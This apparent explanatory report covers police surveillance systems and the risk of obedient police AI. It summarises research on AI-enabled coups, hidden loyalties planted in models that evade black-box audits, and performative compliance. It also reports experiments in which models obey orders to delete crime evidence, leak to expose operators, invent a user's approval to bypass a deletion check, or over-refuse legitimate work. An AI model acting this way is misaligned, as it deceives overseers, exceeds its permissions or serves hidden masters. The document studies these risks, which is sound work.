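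Without touching any equipment, Jordan and Gaines also found that Flock had left at least 60 of its Condor cameras open to the internet without a password, according to 404 Media's *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet. We Tracked Ourselves*. Condor cameras can turn and zoom, and Flock designed them to follow people rather than vehicles. Anyone who found the feeds could watch live, download 30 days of video and change the cameras' settings.

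The 404 Media reporter checked this by standing under one of the cameras in Bakersfield, California, and watching himself on his phone. Colleagues hundreds of miles away could see him too. The reporters also watched a camera in suburban Atlanta zoom in on a man on rollerblades and follow him. Minutes later, they saw him on another exposed camera farther along the path. Jordan used footage from the feeds to identify particular people.

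This case is stronger evidence than a flaw found in a lab test, because outsiders watched strangers through working cameras, helped by Flock's own tracking feature. But the people known to have watched were researchers and journalists, and there is no public evidence that anyone used the feeds to harm someone.

Scientific American reports that Brown, the researcher who takes connected devices apart, found more than 150 plate readers from another manufacturer, which it does not name, streaming openly to the internet. The readers exposed video and each car's plate, make and model. *Countering Ubiquitous Technical Surveillance* (2025), a report on threats to law enforcement, also covers police radios, mobile phones and Bluetooth-connected devices. It was published by MS-ISAC, a cybersecurity center for state and local governments.

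### Stolen and shared logins

An outsider with a working password can get in without finding a flaw in a camera. In November 2025, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, to investigate Flock's security. They wrote that malware had stolen the passwords of at least 35 Flock customer accounts (Senator Ron Wyden's office, 2025). Their staff had found this using a public search tool run by the cybersecurity company Hudson Rock. Jordan had also given them a screenshot from a Russian-language crime forum where someone appeared to be selling Flock accounts.

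Some of the 35 may not have been police accounts, since Flock also sells to businesses and homeowners' associations. But 404 Media's *Flock Logins Exposed In Malware Infections* reports that the outlet's journalists had separately found government users' Flock logins in data from such malware. Neither discovery shows that a thief used a password to search for anyone, or that every password still worked.

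Thirty-five is a tiny share of Flock's users, but a thief might need only one police account. About 75 percent of Flock's police customers had joined its national lookup tool by August 2025, according to the letter. A stolen police login could therefore reveal a car's movements across much of the country, while a tampered camera might reveal only the cars on one road.

In the best-documented unauthorized use of a Flock login, a Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) officer ran several searches through the account of a local detective in Palos Heights, Illinois. The news site Unraveled Press revealed the searches in August 2025. The detective confirmed that members of his DEA task force commonly used his login.

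These agents were law enforcement officers, so the case falls somewhere between insider misuse and takeover by outsiders. But they had no right to use that account, and Flock neither detected nor blocked them. The audit log would have listed their searches under the detective's name. A criminal with the same password could have used the account in the same way.

### Flock's reply on multi-factor authentication

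Multi-factor authentication would have made a stolen password much less useful. Flock offered it but did not require it, as the company confirmed to Congress in October 2025. The Palos Heights police switched it on only after a reporter discovered the password sharing. The lawmakers argued that Flock's policy was probably an unfair business practice, and cited four earlier cases in which the FTC had taken that view of other companies.

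Lukens notes in *Flock Camera System Breach* that since October 2024 the FBI has required multi-factor authentication for everyone who accesses criminal justice information.

Flock's chief legal officer, Dan Haley, replied that the company had switched the feature on by default for new customers in November 2024 and that 97 percent of its police customers now used it. TechCrunch's *Lawmakers say stolen police logins are exposing Flock surveillance cameras to hackers* reports that the other 3 percent had declined and estimates that this could mean dozens of agencies. Flock has more than 5,000 police departments as customers, according to the lawmakers' letter, and 3 percent of that is about 150.

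In a fact sheet attached to a city's meeting papers, Flock Safety tried to rebut the claim that "Flock does not require Multi-Factor Authentication" by saying that the feature was on by default and that the vast majority of police customers used it or a single sign-on system. Both statements could be true even if Flock does not require the feature. The FTC did not respond to Smalley's request for comment for *Lawmakers ask FTC to probe Flock Safety's cybersecurity practices*.

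Flock began requiring multi-factor authentication for all logins in early August 2026, nine months after the letter, WSB-TV reported. Langley (2026), the company's chief executive, presented the requirement as part of a package that also included an outside security review and a program for handling reports of flaws.

The requirement keeps out most thieves who have only a password. It also makes casual sharing harder because, as the lawmakers explained, an account's owner would have to approve each login from a new computer, though a detective who wants to help a colleague can still do so. The lawmakers warned that criminals can intercept codes sent by text message or trick users into revealing them, and they wanted Flock to require a kind of authentication that resists such tricks. Login requirements do not protect cameras that are open to the internet without a password.

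Flock also hired the security firm Bishop Fox to try to break into its systems. The testers found critical and high-severity flaws, the two most serious categories, and Flock has since fixed them and had the fixes independently checked, according to the title of a September 2026 post listed by Flock Safety. In its public summary, Flock Safety (2026) said that nobody outside the company had accessed customer data or systems "as a result of this testing". This statement covers only the test, so it doesn't rule out that someone else had found the same flaws earlier. Only customers can download the full report, so the people whose cars the network records can't check how serious the flaws were.

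## The theory of what an obedient AI police force would let its commanders do

Officers who use a police system to stalk people and hackers who break into it act against the wishes of the agency that runs it, but a commander who gives an unlawful order has the agency's support. The main obstacle inside the agency is that some of the people needed to carry out the order may refuse. Some researchers fear that AI will remove that obstacle. Nobody has yet run a police force this way, so their case rests on reasoning and on the history of armies and governments.

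### Why an unlawful order needs many people

The argument has four steps:

1. Rulers and commanders need many other people to enforce their orders.
2. Those people can refuse an order, delay it or leak it.
3. AI systems could do these people's work, and developers could build the systems to obey.
4. Replacing the people would therefore remove one of the checks on unlawful power.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published by the AI strategy research group Forethought, applies this to the extreme case of a small group seizing a whole state. They point out that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and a workforce. The same holds for any large police operation. To round up a few hundred protesters, a chief needs people to identify them, find them, detain them, guard them and write up the charges.

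People in such jobs do sometimes refuse. During South Korea's martial-law crisis in 2024, military commanders refused orders, and this probably prevented a greater catastrophe, according to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*. Officials may also resist more quietly, by "slow-rolling" an order (delaying it until it fails) or telling outsiders about it. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, Davidson said that President Trump had run into friction with the US military when he wanted its help in deterring certain protests.

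Governments could replace these people for ordinary reasons, such as saving money or improving services. Some leaders might also want more obedient staff, but the check would weaken whatever the motive. Forethought expects pressure to make government systems follow the law, but worries that leaders will overcome that pressure. It doesn't assume that AI will obey leaders slavishly by default.

The conclusion concerns only one check, and courts, legislatures, elections and the press would remain. But Forethought considers the existing checks weak where governments hold exclusive powers, such as surveillance and "punitive law enforcement". Legislators often cannot see what agencies are doing, and AI companies are poorly placed to watch for abuse because government contracts often forbid them to retain any data.

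### How much protection numbers give

Suppose that an order needs *n* people, and that each has the same chance *p* of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that nobody refuses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls as *n* grows. If *p* is 5 percent, the chance is about 60 percent for ten people, 0.6 percent for 100, and practically zero for 1,000.

Real people don't decide independently. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers in a coup mainly want to end up on the winning side, so each watches what the others seem likely to do. Plotters exploit this by capturing a radio station and announcing that the army supports them. Some gather the top generals in a room, declare that everyone present has agreed, and wait to see if anyone objects.

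In the most extreme case, everyone obeys or refuses together. The chance that nobody refuses is then 95 percent, whether the order requires ten people or 1,000. Requiring many people to carry out an order protects the public only to the extent that they judge for themselves, or that a few open refusals persuade the rest that the order will fail.

One refusal may not achieve much. If each of 1,000 officers has a 5 percent chance of refusing, about 50 would refuse, which leaves 950 to do the work. A single refusal matters most when the person holds a post essential to the plan, or takes the story to a court or a newspaper.

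With AI, the assumption of independence becomes weaker still. A thousand copies of one model have had the same training, so they are closer to one decision-maker than to a thousand. If the developer has trained the model to obey, more copies add no protection. Davidson proposes restoring some independence by using rival suppliers. For example, one company's AI might control a military robot while another company's AI could shut it down.

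### Three risk factors, and which of them reach the police

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three risk factors for an AI-enabled coup: AI that is openly loyal to an institution's leaders, AI with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to very powerful AI.

Open loyalty to leaders, in which developers build AI to put those leaders' instructions first, applies most directly to policing. A police chief has lawful authority over the department, so a request for software that follows the chief's orders will sound reasonable. Forethought imagines a popular president who deploys AI throughout the executive branch and demands that it prioritize presidential directives, with only minimal checks for legality. Officials resign in protest, but the president replaces human staff with the AI anyway.

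Obedient AI could change policing long before any coup. Governments hold many legal powers that they don't fully use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labor, a leader could watch political opponents closely and enforce every minor law against them. Such selective enforcement would be hard to prove. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of AI at the US tax agency that picks the president's opponents for audits. The AI might leave no record of a conscious decision for the victims to challenge in court.

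A hidden loyalty would reach the police through a supplier, and few police departments could inspect a model themselves. Forethought thinks the most likely beneficiary is an executive at a leading AI company. An AI with a hidden loyalty would betray its commanders as well as the public, so it is a different danger from an AI that is too obedient to its commanders. In April 2025, Forethought judged that it would be very difficult to build a hidden loyalty into a prominent model without being noticed, but expected this to become much easier as AI takes over AI development.

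Exclusive access has the least to do with the police. The fear is that a few executives or officials will control AI that is far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. Police departments mostly buy commercial products that other customers can also buy. A national government with such an advantage might use it to direct its police, but they would not be the source of the danger.

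Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 percent but called the figure "very made up", so it is best read as a sign of how seriously he takes the risk.

### What today's police AI leaves to people

Forethought acknowledges that all three risk factors depend on AI much more capable than that of April 2025, and that the two concerning loyalty also depend on key institutions deploying it. Models have improved greatly since then, but police forces have handed over far less of their work to AI than the theory requires. The products they use, such as Draft One and eSleuth AI's software, are mostly advisory. Arrests still require human officers, and Forethought says robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at all physical tasks.

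This is a good reason to doubt that an obedient AI police force is close. It's a weaker reason to think that the human check is intact, because software that only advises can still reduce the number of people needed to carry out an order. Suppose that following several hundred activists' cars once took 1,000 officers and now takes ten, each with a login to a plate-reader network. If each officer independently has a 5 percent chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refuses rises from practically zero to about 60 percent, even though the software makes no decisions. There are also 990 fewer people who could leak the plan.

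Sceptics can also point out that human forces have often obeyed unlawful orders. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and every coup needs some people to go along with it. Military coups are rare in mature democracies, however, which Forethought attributes to soldiers who are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. Human refusal is therefore a real check in some places but a poor one in others, and an AI that reliably refused unlawful orders could improve on it.

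### Law-following AI and AI henchmen

In 2025 four legal scholars, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, proposed in *Law-Following AI* that governments require law-following AI. Such an AI serves its principal, the person or body it works for, but refuses to break a defined set of laws on the principal's behalf. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law when the likely benefit to its principal outweighs the risk to its principal. A henchman may still obey most laws, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid a traffic stop. O'Keefe and colleagues expect some buyers to prefer henchmen, so they don't want to leave the choice to the market.

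They ask AI to follow the most important laws, not every law. In their view, these are the central parts of constitutional and criminal law, and basic tort law, which lets people sue over wrongs such as negligence. It matters far more that a government agent respects the Constitution and doesn't commit murder than that it never jaywalks. For police AI, the most important laws would presumably include the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches and seizures. The exact list remains open.

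Legal duties currently fall on persons, and an AI agent isn't one, so strictly speaking it has no laws to follow. O'Keefe and colleagues propose making AI agents "legal actors", a new category with duties but not necessarily rights.

The agent then has to judge whether a particular order is legal. It could form its own view from the statutes and past cases, but it might reach a very unorthodox conclusion and act on it. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer that the agent predict how a court would rule. The prediction would have to ignore any chance of bribing the judge, hiding evidence or obtaining a pardon, since these can change what happens to the offender without making the act lawful. Prediction also works badly for the many rules that bind the executive branch but are unlikely ever to come before a court. In hard cases the agent could consult a human lawyer, though consulting one about every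 order would make it very slow.

They put government AI agents first because the threats that restrain human officials don't work on software. An officer who carries out an unlawful order risks prison, a lawsuit and a ruined reputation. An AI agent faces none of these, and legal immunities often protect the government that deployed it.

O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate the problem with a prisoner who needs daily medicine to prevent permanent eye damage. The warden, offended by something the prisoner said to a guard, forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine. The prisoner can sue a human warden under a federal civil rights law, and the state will probably pay the damages. But that law applies only to a "person". If an AI warden had forged the note, the prisoner could not sue the AI, the medical staff it had deceived, or a state with strong immunity from lawsuits.

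O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan feel most strongly about the government's most coercive domestic powers, which they list as surveillance, investigations, prosecutions, law enforcement and incarceration. They suggest that Congress refuse to fund AI agents for such work until the government has shown, by a specified test, that the agents follow the law. Most American police officers work for cities, counties or states, so a condition on federal agencies' budgets would not cover them unless Congress also attached it to its grants to local police.

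### Unjust laws and unclear ones

A law-following AI would enforce bad laws as faithfully as good ones. In Iran, it would have no obvious reason to refuse to identify women who aren't wearing the mandatory headscarf.

O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the law allows some immoral acts and compels others. They reply that an AI needs some limits beyond its user's wishes, and that in a republic the law is a more legitimate source of them than the values of an AI company's staff. Legal systems also have courts to settle disagreements, which ethics lacks. They would let AI have moral constraints as well. Their reply is persuasive for a working democracy, but legal limits offer little protection against a leader who takes control of the law first. Davidson describes how heads of state have done this by filling courts and legislatures with loyalists, and gives Venezuela as the clearest case.

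Current models may already defer to rules too readily. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) found that language models with safety training routinely refuse to help users get around rules, even when the rules are unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority. The study tested requests to evade rules, so it doesn't show how a model would respond to an order to enforce one. A summary of the paper in Philosophy of Computing recommends that developers train models to recognize when a rule deserves no authority. But a model trained to make that judgment could also reject a legitimate law, and O'Keefe and colleagues turned to the law partly to avoid leaving such judgments to AI companies.

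Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, raised the worry that AI might make countries too stable. The United States began with an illegal break from Britain. Davidson conceded that even a nuanced requirement to follow the law might lock in too much. O'Keefe and colleagues likewise think some disobedience is probably necessary for legal systems to develop.

O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* that people often dislike perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, such as traffic laws. Legislators may also have written a rule on the assumption that police would rarely apply it.

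When a law is unclear, someone has to decide whether the AI should follow its wording or its purpose. In the United States, the president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, a power usually delegated to the Justice Department. A president who wanted AI to carry out an unlawful order could therefore have government lawyers declare the order lawful. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan see good arguments that Congress could still require the AI to follow the law, but they want a stronger case before relying on those arguments.

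### Refusals in an emergency

An AI that refuses too readily can get people killed. The workshop proceedings describe an autonomous weapon that wrongly refuses to attack a lawful target, endangering the soldiers who depend on it. A police AI might similarly refuse to trace a kidnapper's car for lack of a warrant that the law doesn't require.

O'Keefe and colleagues are open to letting AI take some actions that may turn out to be illegal, which would prevent some of these mistakes, but they have not settled how much legal risk to allow. An emergency override would also help, but it would give a commander with an unlawful plan a reason to declare an emergency. Forethought expects leaders to face less scrutiny in a crisis, when they may rush to deploy AI without adequate safeguards.

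Courts usually can't rule on an order while officers are waiting to act on it. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that panels of randomly chosen district judges be the first to hear disputes about the law governing AI agents, so that a single judge couldn't change the behavior of every law-following agent at once. A panel's ruling would settle the rule for later cases, but the AI would still have to make the first decision on its own.

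O'Keefe and colleagues quote a suggestion from *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future of AI, that military AI should stay out of a constitutional crisis and leave it to human soldiers. Davidson's account of coups suggests that staying out may not be neutral. He told AXRP that a plotter could succeed with the secret loyalty of only 10 percent of the AI systems if the other 90 percent defaulted to inaction. In policing, too, an AI that stands aside may in effect help whoever acts first.

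### Whether lawful behavior would last

A perfect list of laws is useless if developers can't get AI to follow it. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, warns of "performative compliance", in which an AI behaves lawfully during tests and differently once oversight weakens. She cites experiments in which models broke explicit prohibitions. If she is right, an agency could certify an AI that had only learned to pass the test.

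Hernandez Delgado also finds no technical reason to think that law is easier to build into AI than moral values. An agent that follows the letter of the law may exploit loopholes. If the law required a stated reason for every plate search, for example, the agent could supply a plausible reason every time. Following the spirit of the law requires moral and social judgment about what the law is for, which brings back the disagreements about values that O'Keefe and colleagues hoped to avoid.

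The two sides are closer than this suggests. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that current training methods offer no strong guarantee of lawful behavior, and O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan ask how anyone could be sure that a secret phrase wouldn't switch the legal constraints off. Hernandez Delgado finds the democratic case for using law persuasive and thinks that AI could bear legal duties without being a person. Spain and the United Kingdom already treat certain investment funds roughly this way. She mainly adds that a single test before deployment is not enough. She wants repeated testing, monitoring during use, and the power to restrict the agent or shut it down.

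### Whose control a refusal escapes

Suppose a police chief tells an AI agent to track every journalist who has criticized the department, and the agent refuses because the order is unlawful. The chief has lost control of the agent, but the agent is still following the law. Legitimate control covers only lawful purposes, so the chief was never entitled to the agent's help in tracking the journalists.

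When an AI agent refuses an order, the police chief may be unable to tell whether the refusal is correct, a malfunction, or the result of a hidden loyalty disguised by a legal excuse. An agent that can refuse unlawful orders can also refuse lawful ones by mistake. Someone independent of the chief therefore has to be able to review the refusal, which requires a trustworthy record of the order and the response. The reviewer would also need to check the orders the agent obeyed, because a commander who gives unlawful orders has no reason to complain when the agent carries them out.

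Responsibility is harder to assign with an AI than with a human officer, who can explain a refusal in court and face punishment for a bad one. O'Keefe and colleagues report that some participants at the 2025 workshop feared that giving AI its own legal duties would draw attention away from the companies that build it. Others thought that an AI accused of breaking the law would need some rights, such as a right to appeal, for the process to be fair.

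O'Keefe and colleagues would limit the supplier's power to decide which orders count as unlawful by having the agent follow democratically made laws. Until a legislature chooses which laws the agent must follow, the supplier has to choose them. If the supplier builds in no refusals at all, it sells the police chief an agent that will carry out unlawful orders.

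## Experiments on whether AI models obey unlawful orders or act against their operators

People who fear an obedient AI police force assume that software will carry out orders that many people would refuse. Researchers have tested this assumption and the opposite fear, that a model will act against the person directing it. Most of the tests took place in games, imaginary companies or simulated wars, so applying the results to a police department requires some argument.

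### People and models told to cheat

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) provides the clearest comparison. Participants rolled a die in private and earned one cent for reporting a 1, two cents for a 2 and so on, so they could earn more by lying.

To test obedience, the researchers had 390 people write instructions for someone else to report the rolls for them. They gave these instructions to 975 other people, who earned a bonus for complying, and to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. Both almost always followed instructions to be honest. When instructed to cheat as much as possible, people complied 42 percent of the time and GPT-4 93 percent, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the study, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*.

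In a second game, participants declared their earnings, and 35 percent of the declared amount would go to the Red Cross. People carried out 26 percent of the requests to cheat fully, and GPT-4 carried out 61 percent. Three other models also complied with most requests to cheat fully on the die rolls.

Köbis and colleagues also studied the people giving the instructions. Of those who reported their own die rolls, 95 percent were honest. Some participants told a program exactly which number to report for each roll, and about 75 percent of them asked for honest reports. Others only set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", and about 15 percent of them chose honesty. A police chief could similarly tell an AI agent to raise the number of solved cases without saying how, and an agent that screened orders for illegality would not flag the order.

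The researchers then added warnings to the models' instructions. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed right after the user's request, worked better than general reminders about fairness and integrity. A police department using this method would have to foresee each kind of misuse and write a ban for it, and a chief who planned the misuse could leave the ban out.

The stakes in these games were tiny. A police officer who receives an unlawful order faces more pressure to obey and more danger in obeying, so people could refuse more or less often in real life. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and some newer models refuse requests that are much more serious.

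### Orders to break the law

In March 2026, *The Dictatorship Eval* (Hall) tested five newer models on 138 scenarios inspired by the methods of authoritarian governments. The requests included mass surveillance, disinformation and tracking down a company's critics. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every request that stated its purpose openly, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with half, and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80 percent. In one scenario close to police work, GPT-5.4 refused to build a system that would disrupt protests and use face recognition to identify the organizers.

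These differences almost vanished when Hall asked for routine programming on software with an obviously authoritarian purpose, and all five models complied almost every time. GPT-5.4, for example, fixed a bug in a social credit database. Hall concludes that models can't yet evaluate the systems they contribute to. That can't be the whole explanation, because in at least one case Claude Opus 4.6 flagged "a significant concern" about the code and did the work anyway.

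The programming result matters for policing because most people or agents working on an unlawful operation receive ordinary tasks, such as merging two lists of names, rather than an order that describes the whole plan. Hall also gives the argument against expecting models to refuse such tasks: the same request could come from a legitimate public agency or a repressive one, and the model often lacks the information to distinguish them.

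Hall's numbers are somewhat uncertain because AI models did the scoring and he had not yet checked a sample against human judgments. He also tested the models without any of the standing instructions that a police supplier would normally add.

In later results covering 20 models, Claude Fable 5 refused 91 percent of requests to help a dictator and Llama 4 Maverick refused none, according to *The Alignment Tax*, a blog post from Live in the Future. The 91 percent figure doesn't show how often Fable 5 refuses legitimate work, although the post describes the smartest models as "paralyzed".

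Hall wrote in his newsletter, Free Systems, that Anthropic, which makes Claude, now uses his test to train its models as well as evaluate them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, which reports the company's tests of that model, describes one of its measures only as "inspired by" Hall's. If Hall is right about the training, a high score partly reflects practice. He wants new scenarios that developers can't see in advance. He also thinks a powerful official or the head of an AI company will always be able to get around a model's refusals.

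One scenario in *ABench* (2026) puts the model in the role of a police captain responsible for counterterrorism intelligence. A governor wants voters in border counties to pass a national security check before they can vote, and asks the captain to support the plan. Most models failed to recognize that the plan violated the constitutional right to vote. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best and refused to support it. The scenario tested only what the models would argue, so it does not show how they would act.

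*I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested whether AI models would obey an order to destroy evidence of a crime. In the scenario, an AI agent at an imaginary company sees messages from an employee who has discovered fraud and later writes that he is bleeding in the basement. The chief executive orders the agent to delete the messages. The researchers ran the scenario ten times on each of 16 models. Twelve complied at least half the time, and seven complied every time, gentic.news reported. Some models noted in their reasoning that the messages were evidence of a crime and then deleted them. A police chief who told an agent to erase the log of his own searches would be giving a similar order.

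In Stanley Milgram's experiments, an authority figure told volunteers to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks, and many continued to the maximum. The Brief's *Do AI chatbots obey harmful orders under pressure?* (2026) summarizes a version with 11 open-source models, most of which reached or approached the maximum shock before refusing. Testing a model with a single clear request may therefore overstate how reliably it would refuse after a long series of small steps.

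### Refusing crimes and following the law

A model that refuses to commit blatant crimes can still break the law while doing its work. Hernandez Delgado describes a test in which eight models received 322 prompts asking for violations of the laws of war. Most models refused more than 90 percent of them, and GPT-4o more than 98 percent.

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises with three models, including GPT-4o. All three targeted civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 percent. GPT-4o could recognize an explicit unlawful request, but it broke the same body of law when planning military action.

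*WARBENCH* (2026) tested models on 136 military scenarios and found no connection between how often a model refused and how lawfully it acted when it didn't refuse. A police department that chose software by its refusal rate could therefore end up with a product that acts less lawfully than the alternatives. None of the models refused any scenario set in post-Soviet Eurasia, although those scenarios were as violent as the others.

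The exploratory case study *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) is closer to police work. It reports high-risk behavior in surveillance tasks and compares that behavior to earlier military simulations in which models escalated conflicts or fabricated evidence without explicit instructions.

In tests from 2026 reported in *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to*, telling agents to obey the law raised average legal compliance only from 31 to 44 percent, and the best model reached 70 percent. Every model also took actions that its own maker's policy forbids, at rates from 2 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 to 79 percent for Grok 4.3. All the scenarios involved something those policies prohibit, so these rates don't describe everyday office work. The results suggest that a police department can't ensure an agent obeys the law just by instructing it to.

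Some models may defer to authority rather than to law. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) found that models refused 34 percent of requests for flyers and poems criticizing restrictive governments, compared with 14 percent for permissive ones. This pattern favors governments that punish criticism, though developers may have wanted to keep users out of legal trouble.

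Pattison and colleagues, who had found that models refuse to help people evade unjust rules, announced a follow-up study using authoritarian actions like those in Hall's test. They say models again deferred too much to authority when users asked for help evading such actions. Such a model could help a repressive police force run its surveillance system and also refuse to help a citizen avoid it.

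### Models that act against the people directing them

Some models have gone beyond refusing and tried to expose their users. In the experiment with the bleeding employee, for example, some models called for reporting the case to the authorities. One behavior Anthropic scores is "whistleblowing", which it defines as unprompted leaking to expose wrongdoing. Its tests of Claude Opus 4.8, published in May 2026, still found such behavior in cases of extremely serious misuse by an organization.

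Anthropic therefore recommends against giving these models both powerful tools and information that a reasonable person could read as evidence of serious institutional wrongdoing. Parts of a police department fit that description. An agent that reviews body-camera footage or complaints against officers will come across evidence of misconduct, and it may need access to email and case records to do its job.

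Whistleblowing by an agent could strengthen or weaken legitimate control. If an agent had noticed police chief Michael Steffman's midnight searches for his former girlfriend's car and alerted the Georgia Bureau of Investigation, it would have acted against the system's operator. But people outside his command would have learned of his conduct more than a year earlier. An agent that mistook an undercover officer's work for a crime and told a newspaper could get the officer killed.

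Smaller acts of disobedience are better documented. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. In simulated scenarios, the model was slightly more willing than Claude Opus 5 to bypass steps that required human approval. It was also more willing to accept claims of authority that it couldn't verify, which could help someone impersonating a commander.

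Anthropic also monitored the model's use inside the company and found rare cases of it working around restrictions. In one, the model needed the user's explicit approval to delete something, and it made up a quotation in which the user gave it. Anthropic reported that workarounds occurred in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored responses and that the model was trying to complete the user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own.

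A police AI agent that invented an approval would be hard to catch, because a supervisor checking the records would see what looked like a real one. Even at a rate of 0.01 percent, a million responses would include 100 workarounds.

Anthropic's monitoring found no overtly malicious actions or long-term deception. But the company ran most of the tests itself, and another Claude model judged the simulated scenarios. Anthropic warns that the scenarios may not unfold as real situations would, that flaws in them can let the model detect that it is being tested, and that they cover very long tasks only to a limited extent. It mainly uses the scores to compare models, so they don't predict how often a police AI agent would disobey.

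The results also go out of date quickly. Claude Opus 4.8 did better than its predecessor on most of Anthropic's alignment measures, but Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse overall than Opus 5. A department that approved one model can't assume the next will behave as well.

### Looking for a hidden loyalty

A model with a hidden loyalty would be more dangerous than one that occasionally skips an approval, because it would keep serving someone else while appearing to work normally. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built such models and then tried to expose them.

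Researchers trained three sizes of the open model Qwen-2.5 to favor one politician. If a user already held extreme views and acting on them would help that politician, the model would encourage acts such as violence or sabotage. Otherwise it behaved like an ordinary assistant. The loyalty appeared in about 70 percent of the conversations designed to trigger it, and in at most 1 percent of conversations where the act would have helped a different politician.

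The audits relied on conversations with the models and didn't examine their internal workings. Standard sets of prompts never revealed the loyalty when the auditor knew only that a model might have one, or when the auditor knew what kind of situation triggered it. An automated auditing program that adapted its questions as it went also couldn't reliably distinguish the loyal models from ordinary ones.

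Knowing the politician's name helped a little. With the name, the most successful technique exposed the loyalty in 17 percent of one model's answers, or about five out of 30. An auditor who guessed the name and kept asking might have seen several signs of the loyalty. But when Lamerton and Roger mixed the harmful training examples with much more ordinary data, no technique exposed it in more than 3 percent of answers.

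The researchers also knew what they had planted, so they could tell real signs of loyalty from false alarms, which an outside auditor would find much harder. When the automated program had full details of the politician and the trigger, the smallest ordinary model, which nobody had trained to be loyal, gave loyal-looking answers in 70 percent of its audits.

Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate samples of the training conversations, and it identified harmful examples even when they made up only about 3 percent of the data, though less precisely than at higher proportions. They also describe an earlier exercise by Marks and colleagues in which some teams planted hidden objectives in models and others looked for them. Tools that examine a model's internal workings could recover the objectives, but direct questioning never did under realistic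 conditions.

A police department usually has only the finished product, so it can question the model but can't inspect its training data. The supplier may have the data, unless it built its product on another company's model. But either company could have planted a hidden loyalty in the model itself, so its assurances might not be enough. An independent inspector with access to the training data and the model's internal workings would have a better chance of finding it.

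These experiments tested a single, rather narrow loyalty in models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. They show that ordinary questioning can miss a planted loyalty, but they are not evidence that anyone has planted one in a police product.

### Whether a police department would notice

The officers who stalked people with plate readers, and the researchers who watched strangers through Flock's exposed cameras, used software that did what they told it to do, so those cases don't show police AI acting against its operator's instructions. A lack of reported incidents wouldn't show that police AI is obedient, because most of it doesn't yet choose its own steps and has had few chances to disobey. A department might also mistake disobedience for a glitch, or never notice it. Anthropic found its rare cases by monitoring most of the model's internal use with purpose-built software, which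 a small department is unlikely to have.

If a careful review of *n* similar, independent tasks finds no disobedience, the true rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would therefore require checking about 30,000 tasks and finding no cases. A large supplier could do this across all its customers. A 32-officer department like the one in Eloy, Arizona, would have to check nearly 1,000 tasks per officer, and start again whenever the supplier changed the model.

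## Studies of whether human review keeps people in control

A small police department can't audit thousands of tasks done by an AI system, but its officers can check each result before they act on it. Most rules for police AI rely on this kind of human review. Researchers have tested reviewers in experiments, and the arrests of people misidentified by face-matching software show how review fails in practice.

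### What a reviewer needs

Face matching has a well-developed review procedure. One person reviews the software's list of candidates and another verifies the result, according to a presentation from Courthouse Libraries BC, a Canadian legal library service. Police guidelines quoted in *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) call human review "arguably the most important" step.

To review a result well, a person needs enough time, information that didn't come from the software, the skill to judge the result, and the authority to reject it. A case from Reno, Nevada, shows why authority matters. In September 2023 a casino's face recognition system matched a customer, Jason Killinger, to a man the casino had banned for falling asleep there. Killinger was carrying several IDs in his own name, including a driver's license with his photograph. The officer, Richard Jager, phoned his sergeant about the conflict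 between the IDs and the match, and the sergeant told him to arrest Killinger and settle the question with fingerprints, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. Jager had the information he needed to reject the match. But he was a rookie, his department had no policy on face recognition, and he suspected that Killinger had an accomplice at the motor vehicles department. He later testified that the arrest should never have happened.

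Human review of this kind protects people more from the software's mistakes than from misuse by its users. For example, an officer who searches for an ex-girlfriend's car also checks the result, and a reviewer who reports to the police chief would find it hard to refuse an unlawful order from the chief.

### Experiments on officials, police officers and cadets

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) concluded that the vast majority of research suggested people could not oversee algorithms reliably. Green argued that requiring oversight could do harm by creating a false sense of security and making vendors and policymakers less accountable.

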